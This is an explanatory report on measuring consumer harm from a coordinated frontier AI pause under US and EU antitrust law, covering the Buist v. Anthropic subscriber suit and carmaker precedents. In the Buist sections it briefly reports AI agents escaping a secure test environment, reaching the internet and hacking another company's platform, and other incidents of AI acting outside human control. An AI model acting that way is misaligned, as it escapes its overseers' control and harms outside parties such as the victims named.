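# Estimating consumer harm from a coordinated frontier AI pause

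## What has to be measured when rivals agree to pause

A coordinated pause is an agreement among rival AI developers to stop or slow the training or release of more capable frontier models for a time. Frontier models are general-purpose systems at or near the highest capability available, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Supporters want time to make these systems safe, but in the United States an agreement among competitors to hold back a product falls under antitrust law. An enforcer or customer who challenges the agreement in court must usually show that it harmed customers, and a customer seeking damages must also show by how much. This harm is hard to measure because it consists mostly of models that nobody has built yet, or that arrive later than they would have without the pause.

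### What a pause might contain

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. None could be confident that the others would follow, as the antitrust scholar Nicholas Felstead wrote in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026).

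Later that year, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a pause that starts and ends based on test results instead of dates. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes how it would work. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, and withholds related research. The other developers are told of the failure and do the same with their own similar models. During the pause, researchers study the capability and put precautions in place. Work resumes once the models meet certain safety thresholds.

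Alaga and Schuett describe four ways of getting developers to comply, each with a different legal risk. If developers pause only because the public presses them to, there is no agreement and little for antitrust law to prohibit. A contract among the developers carries a considerable risk. A shared auditor, with whom each developer signs separately, is easier to defend, though one firm's failed test still holds back another firm's product. A pause required by statute breaks no antitrust law. Consumer harm is hard to estimate because the scheme's length and reach are unknown when the parties sign. They depend on how many models fail, how long the repairs take, and how broadly people read the word "similar".

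By late 2026 much of the discussion had moved from halting to "pacing". In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called a pause infeasible and undesirable but still asked the industry to slow down. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), by the policy writer Anton Leicht, likewise distinguishes a pause, which halts progress and later resumes it, from pacing, which means choosing the speed. The distinction affects the size and timing of the loss, but it matters much less for whether antitrust law applies, since rivals who agree on a speed have also agreed to limit what they offer. The term "coordinated pause" covers both.

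### The rule of reason

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act outlaws "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Taken literally, that would cover most commercial agreements, so courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints. They ordinarily treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors, such as fixing prices, dividing up markets or limiting output, as illegal per se, and presume the harm. Felstead thinks courts could well treat a formal pausing contract this way, because on its face it limits output. He also notes that courts sometimes don't apply the per se rule when they have little experience with the type of arrangement, and nobody has much experience with this one.

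Most other agreements get the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. The Supreme Court laid out its three steps in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018):

1. The plaintiff must prove that the agreement has a substantial anticompetitive effect that harms consumers in the relevant market. Direct evidence will do, meaning proof that prices rose or that output or quality fell. So will proof that the defendants have market power, together with some evidence that the agreement harms competition.
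2. If the plaintiff succeeds, the defendants must show a procompetitive reason for the agreement. Whether safety can count as one is a contested point.
3. If the defendants succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that they could reasonably have got the same benefit in a way that restricted competition less.

The federal appeals court for California and other western states adds a fourth step. It held in *Epic Games v. Apple* (2023) that when the plaintiff fails at the third step, the trial judge must still balance the harm against the benefit. A plaintiff there may need to estimate how large the harm is, not just show that it exists.

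### The basic terms

The relevant market is the set of products and the geographic area within which customers can switch to substitutes. If programmers who are dissatisfied with Claude would move to ChatGPT but never to a search engine, the market includes both chatbots but not the search engine.

Economists check a proposed market with the hypothetical monopolist test. They ask whether a single seller of everything in that market could profitably raise price, or cut quality, by a small but significant amount, often 5 percent. Suppose one firm owned every frontier model and raised a $20 subscription to $21. If so many subscribers switched to open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) that the increase lowered the firm's profit, the proposed market was too narrow and should include open-weight models. A pause calls for the quality version of the test,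 which is harder to run because there is no agreed unit for measuring a 5 percent drop in a model's quality.

Market power is the ability to hold price above, or quality below, the competitive level without losing too many customers. Pausing developers would have it if their subscribers stayed even when the next model came six months late. This analysis applies to products already on sale, but a pause also affects research into products that do not exist yet, and enforcers have sometimes defined markets for the research itself.

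The other terms concern how much customers lose. The but-for world is the estimate of what would have happened without the agreement. For an AI subscriber, it is the models and prices that would have been on offer in 2027 if the developers had never agreed to slow down. The subscribers suing four developers in *Buist v. Anthropic* rely on this comparison when they object to progress "slower than competition would otherwise produce", as quoted in Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). This comparison is easy to confuse with a comparison to the past. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports one group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier. That finding would not refute a claim of harm, because unrestrained rivals might have gone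 three times as fast. A slower year would not prove harm either, since progress can slow for reasons unrelated to an agreement.

Consumer surplus is the most that customers would have paid for a product, minus what they did pay. A lawyer who would pay up to $100 a month for an AI assistant and pays $20 has a surplus of $80. If competition would have delivered a better assistant, worth $150 a month to the lawyer at the same price, the pause reduces the lawyer's surplus by $50 a month even though the bill stays the same.

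A quality-adjusted price is a price corrected for how good the product is. If consumers pay $20 for a model that does two-thirds of the work of the one competition would have produced at the same price, they are in effect paying $30 for the better model. The quality-adjusted price is 50% higher than it would have been under competition, even though the sticker price is the same.

### What each claimant must prove

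The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission can both bring civil antitrust cases. To get an injunction, a court order to stop the conduct, either agency has to prove that the agreement harms competition or is likely to. It does not have to identify a customer who has lost money or estimate the loss, and it can sue before the first delayed model was due for release. A forecast with a wide margin of error may be enough if the direction of the effect is clear.

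To win damages under the Clayton Act, a private plaintiff must also prove that an antitrust violation injured its "business or property". The Act triples the damages proved. In *Brunswick v. Pueblo Bowl-O-Mat* (1977), the Supreme Court added that the injury must be of the kind the antitrust laws exist to prevent. A subscriber who pays the same price for a worse model has such an injury. But if the pausing firms use their idle computers to sell existing models more cheaply, and a small developer outside the agreement loses customers to them, antitrust law does not compensate the developer because its loss comes from lower prices.

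Private plaintiffs still carry this burden if they win the argument over the per se rule. The Supreme Court held in *Atlantic Richfield v. USA Petroleum* (1990) that they must show antitrust injury even when the conduct is illegal per se. A damages claimant who benefits from the presumption of harm to competition can therefore skip the first step of the rule of reason, but must still do the rest of the measurement, including an amount that a jury can estimate without guessing. A private plaintiff who wants only an injunction must show a threatened antitrust injury but no amount. *Buist* seeks both remedies, as Stan reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026). State attorneys general must also measure damages when they sue over their residents' losses.

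The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees qualifying research ventures antitrust review under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. A pause probably wouldn't qualify, because the Act excludes agreements that restrict output, as Felstead points out in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026).

### When the loss arrives

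Three restraints that people loosely call a pause reach customers at quite different times.

Delaying the release of a finished model has the most immediate effect. Customers lose from the day it would have gone on sale until it actually does. This loss is probably the easiest to prove of those a pause can cause, because the model exists and an expert can test it against the one customers had to use in the meantime.

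Customers notice nothing when training first stops. Their loss begins when the next model would have been ready, perhaps months later, and the length of the halt is a poor guide to how long they then have to wait. Anthropic, acting alone, delayed pretraining its next model (the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data) by at least six weeks, as Parekh reported in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026). In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) estimated that a six-week delay of this sort postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. He suspects that this figure is slightly low, and it measures dangerous capabilities rather than the improvements subscribers pay for. Even so, a defendant could easily challenge a claim that counted all six weeks as lost progress.

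Capping the rate of improvement instead causes a loss that starts close to zero and grows. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) develops a model in which halving the growth of computing power halves the growth rate of AI "time horizons", the length of task that a system can complete. Felstead cites a finding by the evaluation group METR that the length of software task AI systems can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, or grows eightfold in a year. At half that growth rate, it doubles every eight months and grows about 2.8-fold in a year, which leaves customers six months behind where they would have been. After two years they are a year behind. These estimates assume that algorithms improve only as fast as the computing power available for experiments allows, which the forecasting paper calls contestable. The value of a model to subscribers also does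 not rise in proportion to the length of task it can handle.

Amodei's proposed "waiting period" of 60 to 90 days would let customers have a new model during the wait but bar its developer from using it to improve later ones, so customers would lose through slower research. Lifland projects that such a rule, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and that of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months, with wide uncertainty around both. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a suggestion by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Under such a ceiling, customers lose nothing until developers reach it. After that, they lose any further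 progress except gains that developers can make by other means.

### The four quantities

An estimate of harm needs four inputs, whichever restraint is at issue. One is the market affected, defined by which customers buy which products. Another is the improvement lost compared with what would have happened without the agreement. That loss has to be measured over the whole period until the gap closes, which may be well after the agreement ends.

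The third is the change in price, which could go in either direction. Less rivalry would normally push prices up. But developers who train less have spare computing power, and AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* observes that the clearest way to earn money from it is to run existing models for customers. In an illustration from Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), cutting the share of computing power used to improve models from 64 to 19 percent lets the share that serves customers rise from 19 to 51 percent. If that happened, subscribers might get lower prices or looser usage limits during a pause, and an estimate of consumer harm would have to subtract that gain.

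The last input is which substitutes remain available during the pause. Customers who can switch to a developer outside the agreement lose less, and if enough customers can switch, the pausing firms have no market power.

In a hypothetical case, a million subscribers go three months without an improvement worth $10 a month to each of them, a loss of $30 million. If a fifth of them find the same improvement elsewhere at the same price, the loss falls to $24 million. If spare computing power also lowers the price by $2 a month for those who stay, it falls to $19.2 million. Only the number of subscribers and the prices actually charged would appear in a company's records. The $10 value, the three-month gap, the share who could switch and the price that competition would have set have to come from other sources.

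## Buist v. Anthropic (2026): subscribers sue over an alleged slowdown agreement

On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in the federal trial court for northern California. They allege that the companies agreed to slow improvements to their competing products, which would make a subscription worth less than it should be. They say the companies reached most of this agreement in public, six days before the suit. Almost none of the harm they describe could have happened by the time they sued.

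### From a staff statement to a lawsuit

In July 2026, senior staff at leading AI labs signed a statement urging the government to support an international effort to slow the development of automated AI. They mentioned the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" it. *Chatbot subscribers accuse AI giants of antitrust law breach* (So, 2026) reports that the subscribers quote those words in their complaint. The quotation helps them because it comes from the labs' own staff and describes competition without an agreement.

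The subscribers also allege that a working group of the companies had been meeting since July, according to Hetzscholdt's *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues that AI-safety coordination could become an antitrust problem* (2026), a newsletter article that credits ChatGPT as its author. The article also reports that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote in early September that he thought no lab had solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their developers intend, well enough to keep scaling at full speed indefinitely. He expected voluntary slowdowns until the industry had common safety thresholds.

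Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12. Musk, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, and Google DeepMind co-founder and chair Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with his proposals the same day, Fortune reported. Amodei had written that it would help if the US government mediated the talks between labs "or at least" enabled them, and that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

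Two days after the essay, by Stan's chronology, Altman wrote, "We do not believe we need to wait for an anti-trust exemption". The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The subscribers sued three days after that. They cite the companies' questions about a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and their going ahead without one as evidence of intent.

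According to Stan, every factual source in the complaint is an executive's public statement or a press report. The subscribers had no internal documents, confidential witnesses or meeting minutes. Public statements may be enough to suggest an agreement, and they show whether the executives wanted faster or slower progress, but they are much weaker evidence of how much any product was delayed.

Product plans would be better evidence. If a company's June plan scheduled a model for February and its October plan moved it to May, an economist could try to estimate how much of the three-month delay the agreement caused. The subscribers can demand such plans only in discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents, and the judge may dismiss the case before then.

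### What the subscribers claim

The plaintiffs are users in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. Each pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and they want to represent a nationwide class of subscribers to those services. They are asking for a jury trial, triple damages and an injunction.

The subscribers treat slower improvement as a restriction on output. They allege that the companies agreed on how quickly their systems would become more capable, much as a traditional cartel might agree on how many units to make. If the judge accepts the comparison and applies the per se rule, the subscribers can establish a violation without defining a relevant market, which they would probably have to do under the rule of reason.

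So's account of the complaint reports only the claim that a coordinated slowdown would limit the value of subscriptions. It mentions no market shares, barriers to entry, figure for the loss, or method of calculating one. Plaintiffs don't have to put a number on their damages when they first sue, so the lack of a figure would not by itself defeat the case. But it is unclear whether the subscribers think they have lost access to a particular model, a general rate of progress, or some part of the monthly fee.

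The proposed class is a clue to the market the plaintiffs have in mind, but the class consists only of people who bought from the defendants, while the market has to include whatever those people could have bought instead. Meta, which is not a defendant in *Buist*, is an obvious candidate. Four organizations that sued over AI safety in November count it among the "Frontier AI Companies" in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). If subscribers regard Meta's models as good substitutes, and Meta keeps developing them at full speed, the four defendants cannot withhold as much from subscribers.

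The class also excludes people who use the free versions of these chatbots. A slowdown would harm them too, and a study of total consumer surplus would include them. Recovering damages would be harder for them, because they would have to show an injury to their "business or property". The Supreme Court held in *Reiter v. Sonotone* (1979) that a consumer who overpays for a product has suffered an injury to property, but free users paid nothing and so have no overcharge to claim. Limiting the class to paying subscribers makes the claim easier to bring, but any damages award would understate the harm to consumers as a whole.

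Under *Illinois Brick Co. v. Illinois* (1977), customers who bought through an intermediary generally cannot recover damages under federal antitrust law. This limit applies to businesses that use the four companies' models through another company's software, but not to subscribers who pay the four companies directly.

### How much the companies would have slowed down anyway

The subscribers object to replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint". They say they support each company's independent decision to slow down for safety reasons, and they do not object to the companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption. According to Stan, they also do not claim that the safety concerns are fake.

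This concession reduces the loss subscribers can claim. For example, the next model might take six months in an all-out race, eight months if each company acts alone but worries about safety, and nine months under the agreement. Subscribers would then wait three months longer than in the race, but antitrust law would compensate them only for the one month the agreement added.

There is some evidence that the companies would have slowed down a good deal on their own. Before Amodei's essay appeared, Pachocki already expected voluntary slowdowns. On September 26, Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time after its agents escaped from a secure test environment. If OpenAI would have paused for that reason regardless of what its rivals did, subscribers cannot attribute the delay to the agreement. The same applies to Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining its next model,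 if Anthropic made that decision alone.

The July staff statement suggests the opposite. If competitive pressure kept the labs from slowing down individually, removing that pressure should make a large difference. Hetzscholdt's article reports a similar point from Amodei's essay, that coordinated pacing would give developers more time without losing their competitive position. A developer attracted mainly by this benefit would presumably have moved faster without the agreement.

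Decisions made after September 12 are hard to interpret. A company that pauses after a security incident may be reacting to the incident, but its rivals' stated plans to slow down may also make the pause easier to accept. Plans from before the summer avoid this problem but are out of date. In July, according to the Irreplaceable Education Fund complaint, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped, reached the internet and hacked another company's platform, and OpenAI took days to notice. Reports followed that several companies were investigating thousands of similar events. A release schedule from June would reflect none of this, so an expert who used it as the but-for world would overstate how fast the companies would have released models.

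The harm to subscribers also depends on exactly what the companies agreed to do. Hetzscholdt notes that a safety working group might discuss testing methods or ways to report security incidents without affecting the speed of development. Such an agreement could do subscribers little or no harm. Hetzscholdt also finds SpaceXAI less clearly connected to the private talks than the other three defendants. If SpaceXAI only applauded the idea and then carried on as before, subscribers to the other services could switch to Grok, and the estimate of harm would have to account for that.

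### Asking the court to stop the agreement

The six days between the alleged agreement and the lawsuit matter much less for an injunction than for damages. In *Zenith Radio v. Hazeltine Research* (1969), the Supreme Court said that a plaintiff seeking an injunction must show a significant threat of injury from a violation that is about to happen, or from a current one that is likely to continue or recur. The subscribers can argue that what the executives announced poses such a threat.

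To get a preliminary injunction, which takes effect before trial, the subscribers would also have to show that irreparable harm is likely in the meantime. Courts do not normally treat the loss of a few dollars a month as irreparable, since money can make up for it later. But they sometimes accept that harm is irreparable when nobody can measure it well enough to compensate for it. The value of a model that does not exist is hard to measure, so the uncertainty that weakens the subscribers' claim for damages would help them here.

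The injunction's likely effect is less clear. A judge could forbid the companies to agree on release dates, limits on training or a common rate of progress, and could restrict what they tell one another. But a judge would be very unlikely to order Anthropic to train a bigger model. Each company could still choose on its own to go slowly, which the subscribers say they accept, and each already knows the others' views from their public statements. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that parallel behavior alone is not enough to establish an agreement.

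The injunction would help subscribers most if the labs are slowing down mainly because their rivals promised to do the same, because ending the agreement should then bring back the pressure to move faster. It might change very little if the labs are slowing down mainly because they are afraid of their own models.

### Asking for money

To seek damages, the subscribers must show that they have already suffered a loss. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a risk of future harm can support a request for an injunction but does not by itself give someone standing to sue for damages.

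Suppose the slowdown costs each subscriber 25 cents in the first month, 50 cents in the second, and so on, as the available models fall further behind those that competition would have produced. A subscriber would have lost about 5 cents in the six days before the lawsuit. The total would reach $5.25 after six months and $75 after two years. These figures are made up, but any restraint whose effects build gradually will follow the same pattern. Hetzscholdt's article accordingly calls proof of measurable harm to date the weakest part of the case.

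The subscribers could argue that the harm began before Amodei's essay if the companies had a working group from July, or if the "several weeks" of cooperation that Lehane confirmed already included limits on development. That would add a couple of months at most to the period of harm, and the subscribers would still have to identify something that the companies held back during that time.

Customers who had paid for a year in advance have a somewhat better argument that they lost something immediately. Someone who bought an annual plan in June may have expected it to include several new models, and the plan became less attractive when the companies said they would slow down. The defendants would answer that they had promised access to a service, with no guarantee of how quickly it would improve. That answer is weaker in an antitrust case than in a contract case, because courts in antitrust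 cases consider what competition would have delivered, whether or not anyone promised it. But the defendants could also say that nobody lost anything until a model failed to arrive on time, which is a stronger argument than the customers' claim of immediate loss.

The defendants may argue that nobody has to pay for a disappointing product, since monthly subscribers can cancel. That argument is weak if the four leading companies are all holding back, because a subscriber who leaves Claude for ChatGPT gets a product that has also been held back. It would be a good argument if only one company had let its chatbot fall behind. The number of subscribers who leave for services outside the agreement would be better evidence of the loss.

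Plaintiffs who sue early can still seek compensation for later harm. In a second *Zenith Radio v. Hazeltine Research* decision, from 1971, the Supreme Court said that when future damages are too speculative to prove, the right to sue for them arises once the plaintiff suffers them. Federal procedure also allows plaintiffs to supplement a complaint with later events. If the case lasts two years, the subscribers can present evidence about models released in 2027 and 2028. Whether progress slowed after September 2026 will then matter more than anything they could have known when they filed.

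The subscribers will also face two standards of proof. Since *Story Parchment v. Paterson Parchment Paper* (1931), courts have been stricter about whether a plaintiff suffered any damage than about how much. The subscribers must first prove that the agreement delayed an improvement they would have received. An expert may then estimate the improvement's value with some margin of error. The subscribers would then have to show that they can calculate the loss for the class as a whole, even though a programmer and someone who asks for recipes lose very different amounts.

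### Requests for an exemption

An antitrust exemption would matter more in *Buist* than in most cases because so much of the alleged loss lies in the future. If Congress exempted coordinated slowdowns from early 2027, subscribers might be able to claim only for a few months when the effects were still small. An informal assurance from the Justice Department or the FTC would not have the same effect, because an agency's decision not to sue does not stop private plaintiffs from suing. The subscribers point out that Congress has passed no exemption and that no agency has ordered the companies to slow down.

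Amodei asked for a narrow waiver, but AI companies have since approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Fortune reports that President Trump had already rejected the industry's calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson has been suspicious of exemption requests, but some senators have tried to add an exemption to the annual defense bill.

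In business, a "moat" is whatever protects an established company from competitors, so the administration's remark suggests a different harm from the one alleged in *Buist*. The subscribers complain that the leading companies will improve too slowly, whereas the worry about a moat is that those companies will keep newcomers out, and then charge more or offer less because customers have nowhere else to go.

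These two harms don't necessarily occur together. If four companies slow down while everyone else is free to continue, outsiders can catch up and weaken the leaders' position. A slowdown protects the leaders only if something also holds back outsiders, such as a safety standard that small developers can't afford to meet or industry-wide limits on progress. An economist would need to know which kind of slowdown the companies are asking for. If outsiders are free to continue, most of the loss is delay, which may shrink as they catch up. If outsiders are held back too, higher prices could last long after the slowdown ends.

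The president's opposition and Ferguson's suspicion make an exemption less likely, so the companies would remain liable for a slowdown for longer. They do not prove that customers have lost anything.

### The case so far

The case number is 3:26-cv-10693. Defendants in federal court normally have 21 days to respond after formally receiving a complaint, or 60 days if they waive formal delivery, and judges often grant extensions. In antitrust cases, the first response is usually a motion to dismiss. As far as press coverage shows, the court had not ruled on the subscribers' theory of harm by early December 2026.

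A motion to dismiss would probably challenge both the alleged agreement and the alleged injury. To support the claim of an agreement, the subscribers can cite the talks between companies, the closely timed statements and Lehane's confirmation, as well as the companies' similar behavior. On the injury, a judge could dismiss the claim for damages but let the request for an injunction proceed, perhaps allowing the subscribers to refile the damages claim after a delayed release.

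A separate lawsuit in a San Francisco state court could also affect *Buist*. The Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and two other organizations are suing the same four companies and Meta under California's Unfair Competition Law. They want an injunction because of incidents in which AI systems acted outside human control. Some of the victims they mention, such as the University of New Mexico's digital library, were outsiders whose losses would not appear in an estimate of what subscribers lost. If the state court ordered the companies to restrict development, the but-for world in *Buist* would change from that date, because subscribers would have had to wait for some of the missing improvements even if the companies had never made an agreement.

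## Carmakers accused of holding back technology (1969–2021)

The *Buist* subscribers are not the first to claim that rival companies agreed to improve their products slowly. The US government brought such a case against Detroit's carmakers in 1969, and the European Commission fined German carmakers in 2021. Neither public enforcer had to estimate what customers lost. Private plaintiffs also sued over both sets of allegations. Those who wanted damages had to show their own loss, but courts dismissed their claims before any judge had to consider a figure.

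### The smog case

The federal government had encouraged carmakers to work together on devices to clean up exhaust fumes, which caused about 60 percent of US air pollution. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, the Automobile Manufacturers Association. According to Time's *Autos*, the department accused them of using their cooperation for "hindering and delaying" the devices as far back as 1953.

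The government alleged that the companies had stopped competing to research, develop, make and install pollution controls, and to buy other people's patents on them. One example was crankcase ventilation, which sends fumes leaking from the engine back into the cylinders to burn. Carmakers fitted it to cars sold in California from the 1961 model year. The government said they could have fitted it nationwide for 1962 but agreed to wait until 1963.

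An economist could have estimated the extra pollution from that delay fairly well, because the delay lasted one model year, the device already existed, and its effect could be measured on California cars. Multiplying the extra fumes per car by the number of 1962 cars sold outside California would give the total, but not the resulting harm to people. The case didn't require this calculation because the government asked only for an order to stop the conduct, as the judge noted in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Association* (1969).

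After eight months of negotiation, the two sides agreed to a consent decree, a settlement that a court enforces as an order. It barred the companies from sharing confidential information about emissions technology and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of the United States* (1981). The companies paid no fine and did not admit breaking the law.

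The Justice Department later agreed to let the decree lapse. In 1981 the court withdrew its approval of that agreement because the department had not explained publicly how it would affect competition, as federal law requires. The parties then negotiated a new version. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) again came before any testimony and without any finding of fact. Thirteen years after the original decree, no court had decided in the government's case whether the carmakers had agreed to delay anything, or for how long.

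The case is therefore good evidence that an enforcer can restrain such an agreement without proving harm, but very weak evidence that harm occurred. A similar decree would suit an AI pause, because it could bar the labs from exchanging training plans without either side having to estimate the value of the models consumers went without.

### Why nobody recovered damages for the smog

States, cities and farmers sued the same companies for triple damages. The governments sought compensation for harm to public property and the money they had spent because of it, and the farmers for lost crops. The carmakers appealed before trial, so the judges assumed the alleged conspiracy had happened. The Ninth Circuit nevertheless ended every damages claim in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1973).

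The judges read the Clayton Act's requirement of an injury to "business or property" as covering only commercial interests, and the governments had not alleged harm to any. The farmers had, but the judges also required the loss to fall within the part of the economy where competition had broken down, which was the business of developing and selling pollution controls. The farmers were outside that business, "not even on the firing range". The carmakers conceded that an inventor who could not sell a control device would have met this requirement. On the same day, the Ninth Circuit applied its reasoning to a damages suit that ten Chicago aldermen had brought for the city's residents.

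The people who breathed the smog therefore got nothing, however large their losses. Even without this obstacle, the farmers would have had trouble measuring their losses. The proposed class had more than 115,000 members, who grew different crops in different conditions, and the judges specifically noted this as a possible problem.

AI subscribers are in a better position than the farmers were. Since *Reiter*, courts have treated overpayment as an injury to a consumer's property, and subscribers buy the products that the labs allegedly agreed to slow down. If a pause delayed a new drug because chemists had to work with weaker models, the patients would resemble the farmers. Their loss could be far greater than anyone's subscription fee. Courts now weigh several factors in deciding who may sue, but they still usually expect a plaintiff to take part in the affected market, so the patients probably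 could not claim. Damages would then exclude what may be the largest part of the harm.

The states and farmers could still ask for an injunction. When the case returned to the trial court, the carmakers argued that the consent decree had already stopped the conduct, so there was nothing left for an injunction to forbid, according to the judge's order in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*. The *Buist* subscribers would face the same argument if the Justice Department settled with the AI labs first.

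### What the German carmakers agreed

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which pollute the air. Many modern diesel cars remove them by injecting a fluid called AdBlue into the exhaust. Using more fluid can clean the exhaust better, but the tank then empties sooner or has to be bigger. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, held regular technical meetings to develop these systems. Competition law allows such cooperation within limits.

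On June 25, 2009, the carmakers agreed to use small AdBlue tanks that would last 10,000 kilometers between refills, according to the European Commission's *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji* (2021), the Polish version of the decision's official summary. They assumed that a car would use 0.8 to 1 liter of fluid per 1,000 kilometers, which gives a tank of 8 to 10 liters. That leaves little room for better cleaning, since a car that used 1.5 liters per 1,000 kilometers would empty a 10-liter tank after about 6,700 kilometers. The companies knew that more fluid could clean the exhaust beyond the legal requirement in some driving conditions, but they signaled to one another that they would not aim for that.

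But the companies never adopted a common tank size, and their tanks stayed much larger than the ones they had discussed. On October 1, 2014, they confirmed that they could not agree on a single size, and the Commission treats that date as the end of the infringement. BMW Group says in *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers* that it consistently built tanks well above the agreed size, fitted two of them in most vehicles, and added a second cleaning technology that reduced the need for AdBlue.

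This makes any consumer loss hard to find. Drivers with a large tank avoided the inconvenience of a small one. They may still have lost something if the companies' assurances to one another led engineers to clean the exhaust only as much as the law required, but an expert would have to estimate how much cleaner it would otherwise have been. The expert would also have to subtract the weight, fuel and space saved by any tanks that did get smaller.

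The Commission did not attempt such an estimate. Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory* points out that the Commission also did not determine whether the cars met EU emission standards or did better. DW's *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities* (2021) reported that its competition chief, Margrethe Vestager, described the harm as consumers having no opportunity to buy less polluting cars.

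### Restriction by object

The Commission could stop there because Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that have the restriction of competition as their "object or effect". An agreement restricts competition by object if its terms, aims and context show that it is harmful enough to competition that an enforcer does not have to prove its effects. Article 101's examples of prohibited agreements include those that limit "technical development". Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & Antitrust*, call Article 101 the counterpart of Section 1 of the Sherman Act.

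In *Case AT.40178* (2021), a letter to the carmakers, the head of the European Commission's competition department called their conduct "by its very nature capable of restricting competition" on tank sizes, refill ranges and cleaning beyond the legal minimum. It therefore made no difference to liability that the carmakers had not carried out the plan, but the Commission still had to prove that they had made an agreement. It dropped a second allegation, about particle filters for petrol cars, for lack of evidence.

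The rule resembles the American per se rule, but it lets companies ask for an exemption if they show that the agreement has benefits that consumers share and that a less restrictive agreement could not achieve.

A coordinated AI pause literally limits technical development. A good motive, such as the safety reasons the labs would give, does not by itself take an agreement out of this category. In *Beef Industry Development Society* (2008), the EU's Court of Justice found that a plan by Irish beef processors to cut their capacity by about 25 percent was a restriction by object, even though they wanted to rescue an industry with too many plants.

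The letter also listed forms of cooperation that the department saw no reason to act against. The carmakers could develop shared software for dosing AdBlue, because each still decided how its own cars used it. They could agree on minimum quality requirements for parts, because each remained free to set stricter ones. They could standardize the tank's opening so that drivers could use any bottle or pump. They could also prepare a common position on future emissions laws, whereas the 1969 decree had restricted American carmakers' joint approaches to regulators.

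By the same reasoning, AI labs could probably share a test for dangerous capabilities, or agree on minimum safeguards, as long as each still decided how fast to develop its own models. Such agreements would also cause little consumer harm. A common ceiling on training is different, because no lab could exceed it.

The Commission has since punished carmakers for another agreement that weakened the incentive to do better than the law requires. In April 2025 it fined 15 of them and their European trade association about €458 million in a case about recycling old cars, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission fines 15 car manufacturers and ACEA €458 million*. Bird & Bird's *EU: How could this happen?* explains that the companies had agreed to limit their advertising about recycling, so customers could not take it into account when choosing a car.

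### How the Commission set the fines

The Commission based each company's AdBlue fine on its 2013 sales of new diesel cars with AdBlue systems. It started with 16 percent of those sales, in view of the nature and geographic reach of the infringement. It multiplied this by 5.27, the number of years the infringement lasted, which gave 84.3 percent. It then added another 16 percent of 2013 sales as a deterrent, for a total of 100.3 percent, or almost exactly one year's sales.

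The Commission then cut every company's fine by 20 percent because it had never before penalized a cartel solely for limiting technical development, and by another 10 percent because they all settled. Volkswagen got a further 45 percent off for supplying evidence. Daimler would have been fined about €727 million but paid nothing because it had reported the cartel (Reed Smith, *EC imposes €875 million cartel fine on car manufacturers*, 2021). Volkswagen's fine was €502 million and BMW's was €373 million.

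BMW's fine implies relevant sales of about €516 million in 2013. The formula gives a fine of €518 million on those sales. The discount for novelty reduces it to €414 million, and the discount for settling then reduces it to €373 million. The calculation does not include drivers' losses.

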